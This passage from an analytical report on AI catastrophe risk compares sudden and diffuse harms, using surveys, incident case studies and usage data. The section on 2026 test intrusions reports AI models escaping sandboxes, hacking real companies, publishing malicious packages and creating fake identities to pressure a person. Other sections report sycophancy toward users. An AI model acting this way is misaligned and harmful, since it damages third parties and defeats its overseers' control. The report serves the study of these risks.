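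With *K* set at 100, if *a* is 6 and *r* is 0.10, damage settles at 6/0.10 = 60, leaving a margin of 40. The table compares this with other cases.

| Case | a | r | Damage settles at | Shock needed for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slow damage | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | More than 100 |
| Steady damage | 6 | 0.10 | 60 | More than 40 |
| Steady damage, with resistance | 6 | 0.20 | 30 | More than 70 |
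| Steady damage, weakened repair | 6 | 0.05 | 120, above the limit | None |
| Heavy damage | 12 | 0.10 | 120, above the limit | None |
| Heavy damage, with resistance | 12 | 0.20 | 60 | More than 40 |

A decisive catastrophe is a shock of more than 100, which would destroy even an undamaged society. The second row shows Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe. An undamaged society would survive a shock of 50, but the same shock would take a society already at 60 to 110, past the limit of 100. Gradual disempowerment resembles the fourth row, where the yearly harm is no greater than before but people have become worse at repairing it. Starting from 60, that society would cross the limit after about 22 years even without a shock.

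The model also produces a simple polycrisis. The society with steady damage survives a shock of 30, which raises D to 90, and the extra damage then slowly heals. But a second shock of 30 within about eleven years would push D past 100. A society without the steady damage would survive both shocks, even if they came on the same day.

Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about *r*, the rate of healing. Jedlička expects *r* to rise as damage provokes resistance, and doubling it is enough to prevent collapse even in the society with heavy damage. Kulveit and colleagues expect *r* to fall as people lose the means to resist. Resistance could also be dangerous, since Jedlička expects some of it to be violent. An uprising that delivered a shock of 45 to a society with damage already at 60 would cause collapse before the faster healing could help.

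Major-hazard law mostly acts on the shocks. It can still be very useful when slow damage is the main problem, because moderate shocks then become fatal. But prevention also becomes harder. When slow damage is at 60, the law has to prevent every shock above 40 instead of only those above 100, and smaller accidents are usually more common. At some point, reducing *a* or raising *r* would be easier, but accident law was not designed to do either.

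The model represents damage as a single number, although lost trust and lost jobs recover at different speeds. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up repair, and it assumes a sharp limit that may not exist. The model can show that each side's account is coherent, but it cannot show which is true, because nobody knows the values of *a*, *r* or K for any real society.

### What researchers expect

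Few surveys have asked researchers how an AI catastrophe would happen. The most relevant one dates from August 2020, well before ChatGPT, when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". On average, they rated the scenarios about equally likely. But individual researchers had strong and conflicting opinions, so the even average reflected disagreement more than shared uncertainty.

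A larger 2023 survey, also now dated, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question combines extinction and disempowerment, so a researcher who feared a sudden takeover and one who feared a slow decline could both answer 20%. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the question specified no mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still important to know whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern. Both have a point, but van Erven's matters more here. In 2025, *Why do Experts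 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

The best recent evidence concerns a shorter period and less extreme harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities each had 21.6%. The top risks include both sudden and slow harms, and no risk was chosen by even a third of the experts. Overreliance on AI, an important part of the disempowerment argument, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth when specialists rated severity.

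A bigger survey could measure these opinions more precisely, but respondents would still be guessing how quickly a dangerous AI system can gain power once it starts to, whether slow damage is repaired faster than it builds up, and whether people notice the damage while they can still act. Theory is enough to identify these questions, but answering them requires evidence of how AI systems and their users behave.

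## Reported sudden events involving AI

Automated systems have caused several sudden events that harmed people outside the organisations running them. Investigators could usually work out what had happened and when, sometimes to the minute. None of these events is known to have killed anyone, and none came near the legal thresholds for an AI catastrophe. Three of the best documented are a stock-market crash in 2010, an espionage campaign in 2025 and a series of break-ins by AI models under test in 2026.

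### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. The trading programs involved followed fairly simple rules and were not AI in today's sense, but the crash is a useful precedent for accidents among automated systems that react to one another.

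An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth over $4 billion in total. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next, and it would sell more as volume rose.

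This rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the trading was between high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. In 14 seconds shortly after 2.45 pm, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They were passing the same contracts back and forth. The rising volume made the selling program sell faster, while buy orders had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

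The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. But the fall had already spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny. According to testimony by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the exchanges agreed that evening to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones, which affected 286 securities. Sales at half the earlier price were therefore not cancelled.

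The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published their findings within five months, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their staff had reconstructed the trading minute by minute. An SEC official explained in a speech that this was precise enough to establish that buyers disappeared from the E-mini market before the share market.

Responsibility was much harder to settle than the order of events, partly because investigators had no physical source to start from, as they would after a tank explosion. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". The exchange objected that the big sale was an ordinary hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market, including on the day of the crash, and he later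 pleaded guilty.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its AI model, Claude. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into organisations, and in November it announced what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Fortune, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The targets included banks, technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into only a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

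The campaign had an identifiable source, and its victims were far from Anthropic's premises. It was less sudden than the Flash Crash, and its full harm may take years to appear, since a government can use stolen information at any time.

Anthropic could trace the attack described in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) because the attackers used Anthropic's own service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no developer would have had any records to search. Everyone else has to rely largely on Anthropic's account, because the report contains no code samples or network records that other investigators could check. It is also a little puzzling that a Chinese state group would run a secret operation through an American company that monitors its users when it could have used a Chinese model.

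### Models that broke out of tests in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Within about two weeks Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had all reported unauthorised actions by models they were testing.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside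 systems installed within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. A third broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped when it recognised they were real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January.

Meta's model also entered another company's systems because of a misconfiguration. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the test was run by Irregular, the contractor that had built Anthropic's tests. So these five cases look more like one supplier's mistake that affected two customers than five independent failures. AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given the models internet access. One of them created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

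A tank explosion is obvious immediately, but these break-ins went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the January case in August. In July it reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. A sudden event can therefore have a clear start, a single source and a complete written record, and still not appear on any list of accidents.

The records were also hard to interpret. In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation, but it withdrew that view in September. When its researchers edited the transcript of the malicious-package case to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever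 way allowed the task to continue, though it could not find a single root cause in the model's training. It has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the transcripts and interview its staff, so outsiders can check this account better than the one about espionage.

| Feature | Flash Crash | Espionage campaign | Test intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of onset | Minutes | Unclear, as the start date is not public | Hours: Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 |
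| Number of sources | One large sale and many traders' programs | One group using one company's model | Usually one model at a time, with one contractor behind five cases |
| Spread of victims | Investors across several linked markets | A few organisations in different industries | A few organisations, and 15 systems that installed the package |
| Traceability | High for the sequence, disputed for the cause | High for Anthropic, low for everyone else | High for each step, lower for why the models carried on |
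| Delay | None | Possibly years | Little for the harm, but up to seven months for its discovery |

All three events caused harm outside the developer's or operator's premises. The Flash Crash involved by far the most money, briefly wiping out about a trillion dollars of share value, but California's definition of catastrophe excludes such losses. The other two fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

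### What newer models can do to a well-defended network

Anthropic's models mostly gained access by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incidents show little about how models would perform against better-defended targets. AISI has tested newer models against a better-defended target, but in a simulation, so the results are evidence of what models could do rather than of harm done.

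AISI spent five months building the network of a fictional research company, Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the company's research computers in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck probably explains little of GPT-6.2 Astra's result, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

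The typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A criminal could pay for a hundred such attempts with less than $17,000. Progress has been quick. As recently as April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. It also had no human defenders, which may matter most, because a security team might notice an attack that lasts 15 hours. However, the fastest run took just over five hours, and the real companies in the test intrusions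 noticed nothing.

A break-in must also reach something dangerous before it can kill anyone. In April, Mythos Preview failed a separate AISI test involving industrial controls, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could attack machinery. The Zero Energy test had a narrow goal and ended once the model controlled the research computers. Neither test shows whether a model could get from such computers to the controls of a chemical plant.

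### The slow conditions behind each event

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which draws on official inquiries into British accidents, the sociologist Barry Turner argued that sudden disasters usually have a long history, which he called the incubation period. People start with shared beliefs about what is dangerous and which precautions are enough. Events that contradict those beliefs pile up, but nobody puts them together, perhaps because several organisations each hold part of the information or because officials dismiss complaints from outsiders. Eventually something triggers the disaster, and the inquiry forces people to revise their beliefs. In 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and houses at Aberfan in Wales, killing 144 people. Waste heaps there had slipped before, and residents had complained.

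The test intrusions fit this account closely. Anthropic and its contractor believed that the tests were sealed off from the internet. The transcripts had contained evidence to the contrary since January, but nobody looked for it until OpenAI disclosed its own accident. There had also been warning signs in milder examples of the same behaviour that Anthropic had already published, including a model that searched a computer for users' credentials and another that found excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business. Even so, Anthropic's checks before release did not show that the problem was this severe.

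The Flash Crash is a better match for the theory in the American sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow wrote about systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and that are *tightly coupled*, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. He argued that in such systems small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however careful the operators are.

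*The Flash Crash*, a study of trading in the E-mini market, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May 2010 much as they had on the previous three days. But bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous, and buyers were already scarce when a large sale began. One much older weakness was that firms routinely posted placeholder offers to buy shares for a penny, which did no harm until there were no other offers left. A five-second pause in trading helped because it left more time between one event and the reactions to it.

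Perrow's theory explains the test intrusions less well, since a person watching the logs would have had at least ten hours to stop each of Anthropic's runs. Neither theory helps much to explain the espionage case. Anthropic knew that attackers were constantly trying to get around its safeguards, so the danger had not gone unnoticed, and someone else deliberately triggered the event.

If Turner is right, organisations can prevent disasters by collecting small warnings and taking them seriously, which is roughly what the safety-management duties in major-hazard law require. An inspector who asked Anthropic's contractor to prove that its tests were sealed could have found the fault. Perrow was more pessimistic about vigilance and thought that some systems need to be slowed down, simplified or abandoned. No inspection of a single trading firm would have revealed the danger in 2010, although a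 rule about pauses could take effect at the exchange.

Mostly risk, rather than harm, builds up during incubation, so incubation is weaker support for the idea of a gradual catastrophe than it may seem. The open internet connection harmed nobody until a model used it, unlike asbestos, which was injuring workers all along. The connection was more like the slurry behind a mining dam, which an inspector can check before the dam fails.

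Hindsight is also a problem, because Turner worked backwards from disasters, and almost any organisation's files contain warnings that look obvious after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's earlier reports described many kinds of odd behaviour, most of which have led to no known disaster. To find out which warnings are worth acting on, researchers would need to study organisations that had similar warnings but no accident.

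### How often such events happen, and how bad they could get

Case reports rarely show how common an event is, because they leave out the occasions when nothing happened. Anthropic, however, published the totals for two of its searches. The first covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in six of them Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The later search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. The two rates are not comparable because the totals count different things, and neither rate measures the risk in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few people ask a model to attack anything.

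The risk also depends heavily on how often people fail to isolate AI models properly. When Anthropic recreated the misconfigured test as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In a properly isolated test, the same models might have done no harm.

The dates of the reports also make the incidents look more like a sudden outbreak than they were. Four organisations disclosed incidents within about two weeks, but Anthropic's cases had begun in January. It found them in the summer, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. Companies that have not searched may have similar cases.

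It is harder still to judge whether such events could grow into a catastrophe. Each of these stayed fairly small partly because something stopped it. The exchange paused trading, Anthropic disrupted the espionage campaign, and the site that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically. The case in which a model recognised a real target and stopped is less encouraging than it looks, because when Anthropic's researchers reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

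## What data from deployed systems show about diffuse harm

Data on large numbers of AI users show that worrying interactions are a small share of use but very numerous in total. In most cases, the data do not show that AI caused any harm. Harm too slight for an incident report can be detected only by counting across thousands or millions of people. AI companies, hospitals and economists have now made several such counts, some of which provide much stronger evidence about causes than others.

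### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of the chatbot's users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
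| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The first two headcounts appear in an article by the Australian Psychological Society, and the third is calculated from the same total of about 800 million weekly users. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once.

OpenAI warns that these rates could change materially as its methods improve. Its detection system will produce some false alarms if it is set to catch most real cases, and when a condition is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that one user in 10,000 had symptoms of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that the system caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.06% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 real cases and about 600 false ones. The total would be close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but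 only about one in eight of the flagged users would have symptoms. The system could also miss people who say little about their symptoms.

A weekly rate also doesn't determine the yearly total. That total could range from 560,000 people, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

The more serious problem is that OpenAI had no comparison group. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so among 800 million people of average health, schizophrenia alone would affect more than 2.5 million. Some of them would write about their symptoms to a chatbot however well it replied.

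Hospital records come closer to measuring harm, because a clinician has seen the patient. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre since December 2022. They looked for mentions of AI in the records of patients with a psychotic disorder, and judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 people, or 0.013% of everyone whose notes were searched. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, and to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

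The true number at that hospital is probably higher, since the search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about AI. Bergson and colleagues consider their 0.013% consistent with OpenAI's figures, but theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of messages. They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, in May 2024. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because by then far more people were using chatbots and clinicians had started to hear about the problem.

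Heavy chatbot use could also be a result of psychosis rather than its cause. A person who is becoming ill may stop sleeping, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) considers it plausible that psychosis leads to heavy use, or that each contributes to the other. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot yet establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

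### What Claude's users delegate to it

Most diffuse harm from chatbots, if there is much of it, would be milder than psychosis. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three questions: whether the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, whether the user handed over moral judgements to Claude, and whether the user handed over personal decisions, for example by asking what to text a partner and sending the answer unchanged.

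Severe ratings were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgements and one in 6,000 to distort actions. But at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the first group every day. Moderate and severe ratings were also concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

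These ratings measure the potential for harm, so the researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. Both figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice was bad.

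The severe rates are imprecise. In the researchers' check, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale that allows a good deal of disagreement. The AI rated about one conversation in 245 as having moderate potential to distort beliefs. If people would have rated a fifth of those as severe, the severe rate would roughly double.

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), examined a more specific problem: sycophancy, meaning that Claude agreed or praised too readily. It drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026, and about 6% of the people in the sample wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations and in 25% of the ones about relationships. These results cannot update the December figures, because they measure Claude's behaviour instead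 of the risk to the user. Anthropic also says that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked otherwise. The alternative matters because a friend who has heard only one side of a quarrel may also be sycophantic.

### From prevalence to attributable harm

Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate how many cases of an illness an exposure is responsible for. The population attributable fraction, or PAF, is the share of all cases in a population that would not have happened without the exposure:

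PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed, and RR, the relative risk, is the exposed people's risk divided by everyone else's. If unexposed people have a risk *r*, exposed people have a risk *r* × RR, and the average risk is *r*(1 + *p*(RR − 1)). The part of that average due to the exposure is *rp*(RR − 1), and dividing it by the average risk gives the formula for the PAF.

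The table applies the formula to an invented population of two billion adults with 10 million new cases of depression a year.

| Invented case | p | RR | PAF | Cases due to chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of adults use chatbots, which raise the risk by 2% | 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.99% | 99,000 |
| Half use them, and the risk rises by 10% | 0.5 | 1.10 | 4.8% | 476,000 |
| One adult in 1,000 uses them, and the risk doubles | 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
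| Half use them, with no effect | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Half use them, and the risk falls by 2% | 0.5 | 0.98 | −1.0% | 101,000 prevented |

In the first row, a user's yearly risk rises from about 0.495% to 0.505%, which is one extra case a year for every 10,000 users. No doctor would notice such a small increase, but it adds up to almost ten times as many extra cases as a product that doubled the risk for a few people would cause. This is the main reason to take diffuse harm seriously. But if RR is 1, chatbots cause no extra cases, however many depressed people use them, and if RR is slightly below 1, they prevent about as many cases as they cause in the first row.

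The formula measures harm only if the exposure causes the difference in risk. Suppose that 2% of a million people have an illness before chatbots exist. When chatbots arrive, 60% of the ill people start using them, perhaps because they are lonely, and 30% of the healthy people do. Then 3.9% of users are ill, compared with about 1.2% of non-users, so the apparent relative risk is 3.4. With 30.6% of the population exposed, the formula gives a PAF of 42%. It would attribute nearly 8,500 of the 20,000 cases to chatbots, even though chatbots caused none of them in this example.

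OpenAI's 0.15% cannot be used in this formula because it is the share of users who show a sign of distress, and does not measure how often similar people who don't use ChatGPT would show it. A study that compared users with non-users would help if the effect were large. It could hardly establish a relative risk of 1.02, because a small difference in sleep or income between the groups could produce the same result. Randomised trials avoid that problem because they assign chatbot use at random.

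### Grok's sexual images

The source of the sexual images on X in the winter of 2025–26 was clear without an estimate of relative risk. From late December, users asked Grok, the social network's built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children, often by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. According to TechSpot, the count ran from 5 to 6 January, and the other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined.

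Longer counts give higher rates. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, or about 8,300 an hour. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour. The group estimated that 23,000 of these were of children.

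In the Center's sample of 20,000 images, an AI-assisted analysis classed 65% as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error for a sample that large is less than one percentage point, so the gap between 1.8 million and three million comes mainly from what each group counted. The Center included men and children, and the newspaper was deliberately cautious. Both figures count images rather than victims, and one woman may appear in hundreds.

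This harm was diffuse in that its victims were numerous and scattered, though the harm to each was not necessarily slight. It resembles an accident in most of the five features. It began within days, came from one company's product, was easy to trace, and reached victims without a delay of decades. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people. A regulator with the power to order an immediate stop would have known which company to contact. California's definition of catastrophe would almost certainly not have covered the harm, since its list of conduct does not include sexual images.

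### Doctors who work without the AI again

AI could also slowly harm people who never use it, such as the patients of a doctor who has come to depend on it. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

A Polish team led by Budzyń compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it for some patients. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.1% afterwards, according to early figures in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025). If the patients were otherwise similar, the doctors missed adenomas in 63 more patients per thousand. They may have become less watchful when they didn't have the software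 to help them. But the comparison was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

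| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

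Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

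If the loss of skill is real but temporary, it matters most when the software suddenly becomes unavailable. A hospital that always used AI might find more growths than before, until a cyberattack or a faulty update forced its doctors to work without it for a week. The harm would then look like the result of a sudden accident, although the doctors' dependence on the software had taken months to develop.

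### Layoffs and missing jobs

Job losses are easier to count than distorted beliefs. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares these with 319,000 additional construction jobs at data centres. The layoffs average about 5,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies attributed only about 1,200 layoffs to AI in October.

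Subtracting one of Goldman's numbers from the other would not give AI's effect on employment. The bank counts only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI, as the Chinese financial site CFi.CN notes in *高盛AI报告* (2026). A company can blame AI for cuts it made because sales were poor, or replace people with software without saying so. The construction jobs may also disappear when the data centres are finished, and a graphic designer who loses work is unlikely to take one.

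Counts of layoffs leave out people whom companies never hired. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an August 2026 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. If AI is responsible, this is a good example of diffuse harm, because a graduate who sends fifty applications and gets no reply has no incident to report and cannot know which employer bought software instead. But the 19% figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and young workers are often the first to suffer when an industry slows down for other reasons.

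AI's effect on the economy as a whole has been small so far. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists say a wave of AI layoffs has yet to arrive, and that they expect near-full employment, with little hiring or firing, to last through 2027. They think the wave is only delayed, as the full title of Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* says. They could be right, but the absence of layoffs so far is not evidence that a wave is coming.

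Goldman has a historical reason to expect a delay. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have usually waited for economic downturns to make layoffs due to automation. If they do so again, jobs that AI has gradually made unnecessary could disappear within a few months of the next recession. The losses would look sudden in the statistics, and many people would blame the recession.

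### Whether the harm is growing

The clearest upward trend comes from conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 of these, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics.

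The increase could still come from a change in who gives ratings. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 20 troubling ones and 400 complaints about bad code. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the troubling share rises from 2% to 2.9%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems with Claude. The increase roughly coincides with the release of two new models, but it took several months, so the release alone cannot explain it. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell again towards the end of the period.

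Commercial pressure could make the problem worse if companies train their models simply to please users. Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were also more satisfied than average, while those who regretted their actions were less satisfied. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, however, the scoring model that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such replies.

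Developers can also reduce the problem faster than asbestos firms could have, because they can change the product for every user at once. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update produced 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its own standards in sensitive conversations. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a difficult test on relationship advice. Both companies graded their own models' replies, so these results do not establish that users are better off.

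A rising rate would not by itself show that harm is accumulating. It might mean that a million new users each had one bad conversation and forgot it, or that the same thousand people got steadily worse. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. *Who's in Charge?* examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow users over time. In a May 2026 update on its safety work, OpenAI said that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

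Inferring catastrophe from individual harm is even harder. Gradual disempowerment, for example, would require people to lose their collective ability to change course, and even a large number of regretted text messages would not establish that. In the simple model of damage and recovery, these datasets give at best a rough estimate of some of the damage that AI adds each year, and very little information about how fast people and institutions recover. The Norwegian endoscopists are a partial exception, because researchers tested them again once they no longer had the AI. A similar study of chatbot users would have to follow the same people for months and measure how well they make decisions when they stop asking Claude.

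## What controlled experiments show about effects that could accumulate

In randomised trials, using AI has made people slightly lonelier, less satisfied with their friends and worse at fractions, but also better at tests they took without AI. Most of these effects are small, and few researchers have followed participants for longer than a month. The trials are good evidence that AI can change individuals, but much weaker evidence that the changes accumulate.

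Researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, a change their friends would hardly notice. But if loneliness follows a bell curve and 5% of a billion users are severely lonely, making everyone lonelier by 0.1 SD would raise that share to about 6.1%, adding 11 million people, so small effects are worth measuring if they last.

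### Loneliness with and without AI

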